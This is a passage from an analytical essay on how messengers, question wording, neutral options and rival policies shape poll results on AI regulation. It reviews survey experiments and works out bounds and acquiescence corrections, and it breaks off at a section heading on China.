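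and the listener should now put the chance of danger at 80%. A less expert researcher might warn 60% of the time about dangerous models and 40% of the time about safe ones. That warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the chance to 60%.

Self-interest weakens a message in a similar way. If the company that built the model would call it safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't, its reassurance should lower a listener's estimate of the chance of danger only from 50% to 46%. A warning from the same company should count as much as the independent researcher's, because the company would give one 20% of the time when the model is dangerous and 5% of the time when it is safe. This may be why campaigners like to quote executives. But some listeners think executives exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound powerful, or to win rules that keep competitors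 out. If they expect the warning whether or not the model is dangerous, hearing it gives them no reason to change their estimate.

There is some evidence that the messenger's perceived motives matter. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes studies by Tormala in which people were more open to hearing opposing policy positions from an AI system than from a human. Tormala attributes this partly to people thinking that AI isn't trying to persuade them. These studies measured people's willingness to hear an argument, not whether they accepted it.

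Voters who don't have time to study a bill may take their party's endorsement as a sign that it fits their values, or they may back the party whatever the bill contains. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that measures opinion daily, Republicans' average support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. This fits the idea that people follow their party, but Republicans might also trust a government of their own side to handle a powerful technology without hearing a message from anyone.

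### Keeping the text the same

Messengers usually choose their own words, so comparing reactions to their public statements can't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the wording. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) avoided this problem by showing American voters statements by five public figures without naming them. Pope Leo XIV's statement that builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment" won the agreement of 60%. Republican senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man got 44%, OpenAI chief Sam Altman's hopes for faster scientific progress 38%, and White House adviser David Sacks's call to cut red tape 35%. Investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation got 32%, while 31% disagreed with it.

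The Pope's message came first, but voters were reacting to the words, and few people object to moral discernment. To measure a messenger effect, Toscano and Stone would have had to show the names to a random half of the sample. In May 2026, after their study, the Pope issued an encyclical calling for robust regulation of AI (Associated Press, *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, 2026). That makes the comparison more interesting, but it is hard to find an experiment that has tested whether his name changes anyone's view of a rule.

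Toscano and Stone randomised party labels in another part of the survey. They told each respondent that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held a particular position on AI, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. The experiment measured how a policy position affects support for a candidate, so it does not test for a messenger effect, in which support for a policy depends on which politician backs it.

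A conjoint experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to testing the messenger's effect, but doesn't isolate it either. Respondents choose between two proposals, which vary in whether government authorities or technology firms develop the rule. They might reasonably expect firms to write a weaker rule, so changing who writes it also changes the proposal they are judging. A messenger experiment would keep the rule's author fixed and vary only who recommends it.

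### Scientists and journalists

Brodeur and colleagues varied the messenger while keeping the text almost constant. In 2025 they recruited Americans through Prolific and analysed the answers of 2,142 who passed checks for speed and attention. A control group read nothing, and the others read one of two short texts about AI and the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist.

The positive text claimed that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative text warned that adding AI to every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland. To change the source, Brodeur and colleagues swapped "a recent scientific study" for "a recent news article", and "the scientists note" for "the news notes". This required no deception because, for each text, they had found both a piece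 of research and a news story reporting it.

The table shows how each version changed the average answer compared with the control group, on scales from −100 to +100.

| Outcome | Positive, scientist | Positive, journalist | Negative, scientist | Negative, journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| AI will be good for humanity | −0.7 | +4.3 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
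| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | −2.5 | −6.0 | +7.6 | +3.3 |
| Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling | +14.5 | +16.4 | −4.5 | −8.1 |

The message had a large effect on beliefs about the environment. The average started at 8.5. With the two sources combined, the positive text raised it by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4.

Support for regulation changed far less. The abstract lists a fall after positive messages among the findings, but that fall was 4.2 points on a 200-point scale and wasn't significant at the 5% level, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.069). The rise of 5.4 points after negative messages was significant on the one-sided test that Brodeur and colleagues had registered in advance, though it would narrowly miss significance on a two-sided test (p = 0.053). The experiment does establish that readers of the two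 texts ended up about 10 points apart on regulation, but how much each text contributed to that gap is uncertain.

The gap on beliefs was about five times as large, and Palm and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment. Brodeur and colleagues' regulation question was also about environmental rules, so it provides little evidence about support for safety testing or licensing. Support for heating and cooling subsidies responded more strongly to the positive text, probably because that text was about energy use in buildings. The negative text was about chatbots and similar systems, so the two texts differed in subject as well as tone.

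The source made little difference. If scientists were more persuasive than journalists, the positive and negative texts should have pushed readers further apart when a scientist was the source. With $\bar Y$ as a group's average answer, the extra persuasion is

$$M = (\bar Y_{\text{neg, sci}} - \bar Y_{\text{pos, sci}}) - (\bar Y_{\text{neg, jour}} - \bar Y_{\text{pos, jour}})$$

For regulation, the gap was 10.1 points with a scientist and 9.3 with a journalist, so $M$ is about 0.8. For beliefs about the environment, the gap was slightly smaller with a scientist (48.8 points) than with a journalist (51.1), contrary to any expectation that scientists would do better.

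The result for environmental beliefs is more informative than the one for regulation. Judging by the published standard errors, the 95% interval for environmental beliefs runs from about 12 points in the journalist's favour to 8 in the scientist's, a narrow range compared with a gap of 50. The interval for regulation runs from about 8 points in the journalist's favour to 10 in the scientist's, but the gap there is only about 10. A scientist could be twice as persuasive as a journalist about regulation and the experiment might well not detect it.

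Brodeur and colleagues found that the messenger mattered for only one outcome. The positive text shifted people towards AI-enabled fridges by 9 points more when it came from a scientist (p = 0.036). With 14 outcomes and two texts, there were 28 possible comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two such differences.

However, the two sources differed only mildly. A journalist who reports a study relies on the scientist's expertise, and neither source stood to gain from the reader's reaction. Readers might have responded differently to the same text from an electricity company or an AI developer. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a similar result from an earlier experiment on home heating, where the content of the message made a difference but the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness did not.

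### Trust in a source and its effect

Brodeur and colleagues asked participants, before they read anything, to rate how much they trusted information from different sources on a scale from 0 to 100. The control group gave scientists an average of 74 and the news media 47. Despite this 27-point gap in stated trust, the study detected no difference in how persuasive the two sources were.

Polls show whom people say they trust on AI, but not how much a university researcher's backing, for example, would add to support for a licensing law. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources that Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. Other polls find little trust in the leaders of AI companies.

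Trusted messengers may fail to persuade people for several reasons. Readers can judge a text full of figures by more than its source, and they may skim past the attribution. The people who trust scientists most may also already agree with the message, so it can't change their views much. Brodeur and colleagues planned to test whether people with more trust in scientists or the news reacted differently, but left that analysis for future work.

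The largest comparison so far in China of messengers about AI also focuses on trust. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment with 635 Chinese adults from an online panel. Each participant viewed an invented post on Weibo, a social network, for 40 seconds. The post was about either a "visible" or an "invisible" AI risk and was attributed to one of six sources: scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI system. Participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after reading. They also rated the credibility of the information and their fear of AI.

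Zhang's description of the posted data refers to a manuscript, but the results don't seem to have been published in a paper. The data can't show which source raises support for rules, because the experiment didn't measure that support. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two sources only if it were nearly 0.4 standard deviations or larger, roughly half a point on a typical seven-point question. Six sources also make 15 pairs to compare on each outcome.

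### A source that readers notice and ignore

The null result for scientists and journalists might only mean that readers overlooked a few words. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, ruled out that explanation in their own experiment. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing drug imports or letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

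About 95% of participants who saw the AI label and 89% of those who saw the human label believed it. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Support rose by only 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one (interval: 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

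Older participants were a partial exception. They reacted about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The abstract nonetheless describes the results as robust across age.

So people can notice a message's source without finding the message any more or less persuasive. But both labels in this experiment described the author as an expert, and neither suggested a motive to mislead. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people held firm views, and had the AI system argue from evidence and expert endorsements. They suggest that doubts about the author may weaken factual messages less than other kinds, and that an AI label might make an emotional or personal appeal less persuasive.

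People seem to be less persuaded by a messenger they believe is biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT for three rounds about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. The warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, and those who read it argued back more.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A 28% cut to the effect in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment would be about 2.7 points, which is just inside their interval, so their experiment could have missed a penalty of that size. They also told participants only that an AI wrote the message, leaving them to guess at the author's motives, while the other experiment gave participants a motive by warning them that the AI was biased against their party. Even after that warning, nearly three-quarters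 of the effect remained.

How credible people find a source is also a separate outcome from how much it persuades them. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed more than 3,800 people in a British probability sample and found that an AI label made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. A review of 47 studies of journalism, *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, found that AI authorship had mostly null or mixed effects even on credibility. If Zhang's data show that Chinese readers believe scientists more than AI companies, that won't necessarily mean scientists change more minds.

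### Parties, generals and the evidence from other policies

It is hard to find a published experiment that attributes the same argument for an AI rule to different messengers, such as a party leader, a company executive, an AI researcher, a bishop or a general, and then measures support for the rule. The closest work on AI researchers tests messages about how many of them agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. But agreement among experts is itself evidence, so these messages add content as well as a source. The experiments also measured support for AI rather than for rules about it.

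The best evidence on party leaders comes from other policies, so it applies to AI only indirectly. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two survey experiments on a hypothetical American free trade agreement and randomised which parties supported or opposed it. Support fell significantly when respondents learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party backed it. Few voters know the details of either a trade agreement or a bill on AI testing, so they might follow their party on AI testing in the same way.

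How much voters know about a policy seems to affect how strongly a party's position sways them. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, report two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder didn't. This supports the view that voters use parties partly as a substitute for information. It also suggests that a poll describing a bill in detail will understate how much a party leader could move voters who have only heard the bill's name.

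Military leaders can shift public opinion on military intervention. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018), which drew on nearly 12,000 interviews, found that opposition to an intervention abroad increased when people learned that senior officers opposed it. Officers might have a similar influence on rules for autonomous weapons or chip exports, but there is less reason to expect it on chatbots for children, which are further from their expertise.

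AI may also differ from trade and war because the parties haven't taken clear sides. In March 2026, Sanders and Schneier complained in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that few leaders were taking a strong stand. Toscano and Stone found strong support for regulating AI companies among both Republican-aligned and Democratic-aligned voters. Most voters had heard little from their own party at the time, and this support could split along party lines if leaders began to campaign on the issue.

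The lack of clear sides would make it easier to run an experiment without deceiving participants. Hawley attacks AI companies, while Sacks has argued for removing obstacles to them, so a researcher could truthfully tell some Republicans that a prominent figure on their side wants stricter rules and tell others that one wants the opposite. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. Detecting a 3-point effect for each of six messengers and an unattributed version would take about 29,000 people, but if party leaders move opinion by 8 points, around 4,000 would be enough.

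## How the proposal and the answer options are worded

A pollster who names no messenger and gives no arguments still has to phrase the proposal and decide which answers to offer, and these choices matter a good deal. For example, the same set of answers about pausing AI research can be reported as 51% or 67% support, depending on how the pollster treats people who took no side.

### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

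Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Acquiescence can inflate the result whenever a poll asks people if they agree with a statement, including GovAI's finding that 82% of Americans thought AI should be carefully managed. Pollsters can check for it by also asking about the opposite statement.

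In a 2023 supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI and its possible sentience, asked 1,099 US adults about government regulation that slows AI development, wording the question in terms of either support or opposition. It reports that 71% supported such regulation, but that 37% opposed it "when asked instead about opposition", which adds up to 108%.

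Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, had each respondent rate two statements on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One was "I support government regulation that slows down AI development", and the other replaced "support" with "oppose". Because every respondent rated both, this was not a split ballot, in which different people answer each version. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, later combined each person's two ratings and a third into a single score.

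Because the same people rated both statements, we can work out how many must have agreed with both. If $A$ is agreeing with the first and $B$ agreeing with the second, then

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \cup B) \geq 0.71 + 0.37 - 1 = 0.08$$

At least 8% therefore agreed with both, and the true share could be as high as 37%. Sampling error can't easily explain the excess over 100%, since the standard error of the sum would be about 2 points if the two answers were unrelated, and less if supporters mostly rejected the opposing statement.

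However, Pauketat and colleagues excluded people with no opinion from each percentage, so the 8% minimum is guaranteed only if the same people had an opinion on both statements. It is probably close to right, because someone with no opinion on supporting a regulation will rarely have one on opposing it.

Acquiescence may not explain all of these answers. Some respondents may have missed the one word that differed. Others may have had a different rule in mind for each statement, since neither statement describes one. A person who supports slowing down military AI but opposes slowing down medical AI could sensibly agree with both statements. Bullock and colleagues used separate statements instead of a forced choice to capture such mixed preferences.

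Suppose, though, that acquiescence explains the whole excess. A share $y$ of respondents agree with anything, and the rest answer according to their views, with a share $p$ of them in favour of the regulation. Then

$$y + (1-y)\,p = 0.71 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y + (1-y)(1-p) = 0.37$$

Adding the equations gives $1 + y = 1.08$, so $y$ is 8% and $p$ is $0.63/0.92$, or about 68%. Among people who answered the question on its content, 68% were in favour and 32% against. Correcting for the 8% who gave contradictory answers lowers support by only 3 points.

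Acquiescence adds $y(1-p)$ to the reported figure, where $p is real support and $y$ is the share of people who agree with everything, so it inflates support most for unpopular proposals. If $y$ is 8%, a proposal with 20% real support would appear to have 26%, while one with 90% would appear to have 91%. A surprisingly high figure for a fringe proposal is therefore more suspect than a high figure for a popular one.

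The average ratings also suggest a modest problem. On a seven-point scale, someone who answers consistently gives two ratings that add up to 8, such as 6 for supporting the regulation and 2 for opposing it. Bullock and colleagues report averages of 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, an excess of 0.15 points per statement.

Acquiescence may be a bigger problem when researchers try to explain why people support a rule. Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing AI as risky and supporting bans on advanced AI. But they measured both with statements such as "AI is likely to cause human extinction" and "I support banning…", so a person who agrees with everything scores high on both without holding either view, which raises the correlation. The correlation was slightly lower, at 0.60, for support for slowing AI down, where one of the three statements was reversed, although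 the difference may have other causes.

### Introductions to the question of a pause

Many pollsters avoid agree/disagree statements by asking whether people "support or oppose" a proposal. They often explain the proposal first, and the explanation may contain an argument for one side or mention who takes that side.

In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in developing certain large AI systems. The AIMS survey asked twice whether respondents supported or opposed a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, each time with a different introduction. In one, respondents were told that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". In the other, they were told that the letter's critics expected AI research to bring enormous social and economic benefits.

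Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report that 69.1% supported the pause after the first introduction and 65.9% after the second. They note that they didn't systematically vary how they framed their questions. The same people answered both versions, and those who had already backed a pause may not have wanted to contradict themselves, so the 3-point gap may be smaller than it would be if each person had seen only one version. The introductions also differ in whom they cite, since the first mentions a large number of prominent supporters and the second refers only to unnamed critics.

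In April 2023, YouGov ran an experiment that split respondents into three groups. Support for a six-month pause was 58% with no introduction, 61% after an introduction giving the supporters' case, and 60% after one giving both sides. Opposition was between 19% and 23%. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tried.

That summary is fair, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If YouGov had about 1,000 respondents, a common size for its polls, each group would have had around 330 people, and the 95% interval for the 3-point difference between the first two groups would run from about −4 to 10 points. YouGov also had no group that read only the critics' case, so it didn't measure how far a one-sided introduction against the pause would have lowered support. The letter had been in the news for weeks, so some people in the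 group without an introduction may already have known the argument for a pause.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this split ballot in 2025 or 2026. The Future of Life Institute found that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on developing advanced AI until it is proven safe. But that pause has a condition instead of a time limit, and the condition implies a reason to support it. So the figure can't show how much support for a six-month pause has changed since 2023, or whether introductions matter more now.

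### Neutral and "don't know" answers

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also asked Americans about a pause in 2023 and found less support than YouGov did, with 51% in favour, 25% against, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. Its respondents had read messages for and against the idea, according to AI Impacts, a research group that collected survey results on AI. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure.

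Nobody randomly assigned people to one pollster or the other, so this comparison isn't an experiment. The two organisations recruited different respondents, offered different answer options and described different proposals. Rethink Priorities asked about a pause on AI research, and YouGov asked about a pause on some kinds of AI development. Any of these differences could produce a gap of 7 to 10 points. The AIMS survey got 69% and YouGov's experiment got 61% with what appears to be the same introduction, so results can differ by 8 points between surveys even when the wording hardly changes.

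In YouGov's experiment, support was no lower among people who read both sides than among people who read neither. This also gives some reason to doubt that neutral wording explains the gap.

The answer options are a more likely explanation. Rethink Priorities let people choose a neutral answer, and a fifth of them did. The table shows what its results would be under different ways of counting the 24% who took no side.

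| Treatment of neutral and "don't know" answers | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Report them separately | 51% | 25% |
| Leave them out | 67% | 33% |
| Make them choose, and they split evenly | 63% | 37% |
| Make them choose, and three-quarters choose support | 69% | 31% |

Leaving out people without a view means assuming that they would split in the same proportions as everyone else, which might be wrong. If they tend to agree with whatever the pollster proposes, many of them will choose support when a question offers only two answers.

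Among respondents who took a side, 72% were in favour in YouGov's version with no introduction, compared with 67% in the Rethink Priorities survey. Among all respondents, the figures were 58% and 51%. Part of that seven-point difference therefore comes from how many people took a side rather than which side they took.

A neutral answer is also different from "don't know". A neutral respondent may have weighed the arguments and found them balanced, while someone who doesn't know may never have thought about the issue. A neutral option also attracts people who lean slightly one way and people who want to finish the survey quickly. If it is removed, people in each of these groups will move to other answers, and results from a survey that included it can't show which ones. To find out, a pollster would have to offer the neutral option to a random half of the sample.

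Whether a percentage includes people with no opinion can change which proposal appears more popular. The Sentience Institute lists 71% support for regulation that slows AI development alongside 69% support for a six-month pause, but only the first figure excludes people with no opinion. If 10% of respondents had no opinion on the regulation, its supporters would make up 64% of the whole sample, fewer than supported the pause.

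The right way to count depends on the purpose. A politician who wants to know how many constituents back a rule needs the share of the whole sample. Someone forecasting a referendum might reasonably leave out the undecided if they expect those people not to vote.

### "Ban", "pause", "regulation" and "standards"

In the same survey, Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. 70% said yes, 21% said no and 9% didn't know. Regulation had 19 points more support than a pause, which might suggest that campaigners should avoid the word "pause".

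About half of that advantage disappears if we count only people who took a side. Regulation then has 77% support and the pause has 67%. The remaining 10 points could come from the wording, but people may also prefer regulation as a policy. A regulator that approves AI systems as if they were medicines lets companies sell the ones that pass, whereas a pause stops work on all the systems it covers.

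The AIMS survey shows how much support can vary among proposals that all use the word "ban". The next table compares its five proposed bans with the regulation to slow AI development, counting only people with an opinion.

| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Government regulation that slows down AI development | 71% |
| Global ban on developing robot-human hybrids | 72% |
| Global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
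| Global ban on developing sentience in robots or AI systems | 70% |
| Global ban on data centres large enough to train AI systems smarter than humans | 64% |
| Ban on developing artificial general intelligence smarter than humans | 63% |

Three of the bans were about as popular as the regulation, even though a ban goes further than slowing development down. The 8-point gap between the first and last rows is therefore weak evidence that the word "ban" lowers support compared with "regulation". Support for the bans varied by 9 points, so what a proposal forbids can matter at least as much as whether it contains the word "ban". The survey didn't define "AI-enhanced humans", so people may also have taken it to mean something out of science fiction.

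Verbs cause the same problem. AI Impacts lists three results from polls that the AI Policy Institute ran with YouGov in 2023. In one, 82% said we should go "slowly and deliberately", and in another, 72% wanted to slow AI development and deployment. In the third, 62% thought it would be good to stop AI progress or slow it a great deal. A headline writer could describe all three as support for slowing AI down. But "deliberately" makes the first option sound wise, and someone content with the current pace could choose it. The third includes stopping altogether. The questions also offered different alternatives, which can change the results.

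Climate policy research with 60,000 people is the basis for some advice to AI campaigners that the word "ban" lowers support by 9 to 20 points compared with "standards". Potential Energy, a non-profit marketing firm, ran the research with the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and other organisations. The respondents came from opt-in online panels in 23 countries and answered between June and August 2023 (Hadwen, 2023, *Review of "Later is Too Late" report produced by Potential Energy Coalition*).

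Yoder reports in *Most People Globally Support 'Whatever It Takes' to Limit Climate Change* that messages with the words "mandate", "ban" or "phaseout" had, on average, 9 points less support than messages without them. In one of her examples the gap was 20 points, with 54% in favour of "banning" gas appliances in buildings and 74% in favour of requiring "better technologies" and "smart upgrades" in all new construction.

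In that example, the policy changed along with the word. A ban on gas appliances could take away the cookers people already own, whereas a requirement for new construction affects only future buildings and doesn't clearly rule out gas. The 20-point difference therefore can't be attributed to the word "ban" alone. The 9-point average has the same weakness if the messages behind it also described different policies.

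According to Vattenfall's *The messages that make people want action on climate change*, messages about setting standards and upgrading did better than those containing the word "ban". Messages about reducing pollution were also popular, even though that is a limit too. This resembles the AIMS survey, where support for a ban depended on what it would forbid.

Even if the word "ban" puts people off climate policies, it may not put them off AI policies. Many people have gas cookers at home, but nobody owns a superintelligent system, so a ban on building one would take nothing from respondents today. A ban on chatbots in schools would be a closer parallel to a gas cooker ban, because many pupils and teachers use chatbots there.

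A fair test would describe the same rule in different words. Half the sample could read that Congress should ban companies from releasing AI models that have not passed an independent safety test, and the other half that Congress should set a safety standard under which companies may release only models that have passed such a test. Both versions forbid the same releases, so any difference in support would come from the wording and what people infer from it. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind comparing "ban", "pause", "regulation", "standards" and "guardrails" for AI.

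The closest evidence on the vaguer words comes from Engagious's dial tests, in which conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". They may have been reacting to the word, or imagining a larger bureaucracy than those measures would need. "Guardrails" is even vaguer, since it could mean a federal licence or a company's own promise to be careful. If "guardrails" proved more popular than "licensing", that might be partly because people who dislike licensing could assume the word meant something else.

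## Alternatives, costs and competition with China

When a poll asks about a single proposal, respondents have to imagine what would happen without it. Legislators have to weigh a bill against competing bills and the costs it usually imposes. Some pollsters therefore name a rival policy or a cost in the question, which can change apparent support for a proposal by more than 40 points even when nobody's opinion has changed.

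### Supporting a rule and preferring it

Let $u(x)$ be how good someone thinks things would be under policy $x$, and $u(s)$ how good they think things would be if nothing passed. They support $x$ if $u(x) > u(s)$, and they prefer $x$ to another policy $y$ if $u(x) > u(y)$.

Suppose a voter rates having no new AI rules 0, a ban on more powerful systems 3 and mandatory safety standards 5. She will support the ban if a pollster asks about it alone, but choose the standards if the pollster offers both. Both answers are honest, but a poll that asked only about the ban would count her as a supporter and miss her preference for standards.

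For the same reason, separate support figures for two policies are little help in predicting which would win a direct vote. If 70% of people support each policy, at least 40% support both, and those people could choose either one. Even if only 40% support both, the first policy could win by 70% to 30% or lose by the same margin.

### Bans, standards and no rules

For most policies in its June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, the AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between two approaches or say they weren't sure. The table shows six of the pairings.

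| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards for the most advanced AI | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards for the most advanced AI | Ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% | 21% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Local data centre with AI guardrails | Local data centre with no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% |
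| Local data centre with AI guardrails | No local data centre | 47% | 38% |
| No local data centre | Local data centre with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |

Support for banning local data centres was 57% when the alternative was a data centre without AI-specific rules and 38% when the alternative came with guardrails, although the wording of the ban was identical. Support for banning more powerful AI fell much further, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was standards. Time reported a similar pattern from an earlier poll of 1,040 Americans, in which a "third path" of development with guardrails won easily once the pollsters offered it.

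If $B$ is the data centre ban, $G$ a data centre with guardrails and $N$ one without rules, then

$$P(B \text{ over } N) - P(B \text{ over } G) = 0.57 - 0.38 = 0.19$$

so at least 19% of voters would choose the ban over an unregulated data centre but not over a regulated one. For the ban on more powerful AI, the equivalent figure is at least 42%. A headline saying that 57% want to ban data centres would lump the 19% together with people who would refuse even a regulated one.

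The AI Policy Institute doesn't say whether the data centre pairings went to different random groups or to the same people one after another. In either case, chance is an unlikely explanation for the 19-point drop. Even if each pairing went to only a third of the sample, the 95% interval would run from about 9 to 29 points, allowing for the survey's uneven weights. If the same people answered all the pairings, question order is a bigger concern, because someone who has just rejected an unregulated data centre may find a regulated one more appealing by contrast.

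It is also unclear what the guardrails added. They covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and job protections such as retraining, but people who oppose data centres often have other objections. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* describes a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use. The guardrails, as the institute describes them, addressed neither. Perhaps many people care about AI safety rules as well as their bills, or they may have taken "guardrails" to mean that somebody would control the whole project, including its effect on bills.

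When a question names no alternative, each respondent imagines one. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people about new data centres in their area, and 49% were opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Some opponents were presumably picturing a data centre with no conditions attached, and might have accepted one with conditions.

### Eight questions about oversight

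The AI Policy Institute also reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, and concludes that support persists however the question is framed. But the questions describe different policies, so the range doesn't measure the effect of wording.

Three of them asked whether people supported or opposed a single proposal. Mandatory safety testing before release got 71% support, a formal review process before release 65%, and federal testing for national security purposes 59%. Voters may care more about safety testing than national security testing, or may not want the federal government to do the testing. The other five were forced choices, and support ranged from 62% for government-led over company-led standards to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation.

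The formal review process is the nearest example of the same policy tested in both formats. It had 65% support when respondents judged it alone, and 68% chose it over a "light touch". The two versions still differed, because the forced choice likened the process to the review of new drugs.

The highest figure came from the question with the weakest alternative. The no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity, while the standards option mentioned preventing AI from helping to create bioweapons or evading human control. The institute says it paired each option with its strongest objection, but an opponent of regulation would more likely have talked about new medicines, small businesses or China, all of which its own report lists among the sceptics' arguments. Support for oversight was 69% when the choice was between a focus on safety review and a focus on AI's opportunities.

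The choice of rival policies deserves scrutiny because the institute has a position on the issue. The AI Policy Institute's donation appeal, *Help us Advocate for Regulating AI*, gives its mission as reducing extreme risks "through targeted regulation of the AI industry". The institute now describes itself as an independent research organisation, and its founder, Daniel Colson, separately runs the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI legislation. In *New Polling*, the institute's release about a January 2026 survey, an official of the network cites the results as a reason to legislate now. Mandatory standards, which beat both a ban and no regulation in June, are close to what the institute wants.

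To its credit, the institute publishes the wording of its questions, and in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of them on another sample, with similar results. That is reassuring about the panel, but because YouGov asked the same questions, we can't tell whether other alternatives would have produced different results.

### A compromise that both sides can count

A third option can also help to explain the conflict between TechNet's 71% for a single national AI policy and the Institute for Family Studies' 19% for Congress blocking state rules. The AI Policy Institute offered voters a position in between:

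| Who should regulate AI | Share |
|---|---|
| States, until Congress passes federal rules | 50% |
| States, indefinitely | 20% |
| Congress should bar states from regulating | 16% |
| Not sure | 14% |

The institute adds the first two rows and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. TechNet could add the first and third rows and report that 66% want national rules to replace state ones eventually. Both sums are correct because both include the half of voters who want states to act now and Congress to take over later. When a question has only two options, these voters' answers depend on whether the wording emphasizes the eventual national rules or what happens until then.

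### "Even if it slows down AI development"

Some pollsters mention a drawback of oversight instead of a rival policy. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows down AI development, and 9% were against. In the same poll, 91% thought it at least somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, so support seems to have stayed high when the question included a specific requirement and a drawback.

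But slower development is a drawback only to people who don't want AI to slow down. Quinnipiac also asked people to choose among four views on what US AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

Together, the two questions show how few people can have seen the condition as a sacrifice. If $A$ is supporting the standards and $S$ is wanting companies to stop or slow down, then

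$$P(A \cap S) \geq 0.86 + 0.77 - 1 = 0.63$$

At least 63% of the sample, or nearly three-quarters of those who supported the standards, also wanted AI development to slow down or stop. Between 9% and 23% of the sample supported the standards but had not chosen to slow down or stop. The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" could have described a real drawback only for this second group, and some of them may have had no view on pace.

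Other polls from the same autumn confirm that most Americans don't value speed. In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said that AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, which matches the order of Quinnipiac's two largest groups.

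A better test would name something that supporters of regulation would be sorry to lose. CBS News found optimism about scientific advances from AI, so a delay to new medical treatments might qualify. Higher prices would too, since many people mention electricity costs when they object to data centres. Job losses would work less well. Industry groups may argue that strict rules destroy jobs, but many people expect AI itself to take them, and about eight in ten in the October survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workers. Respondents might therefore not believe that regulation would destroy jobs, and their answers would then be poor evidence of what they would give up.

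### Falling behind China

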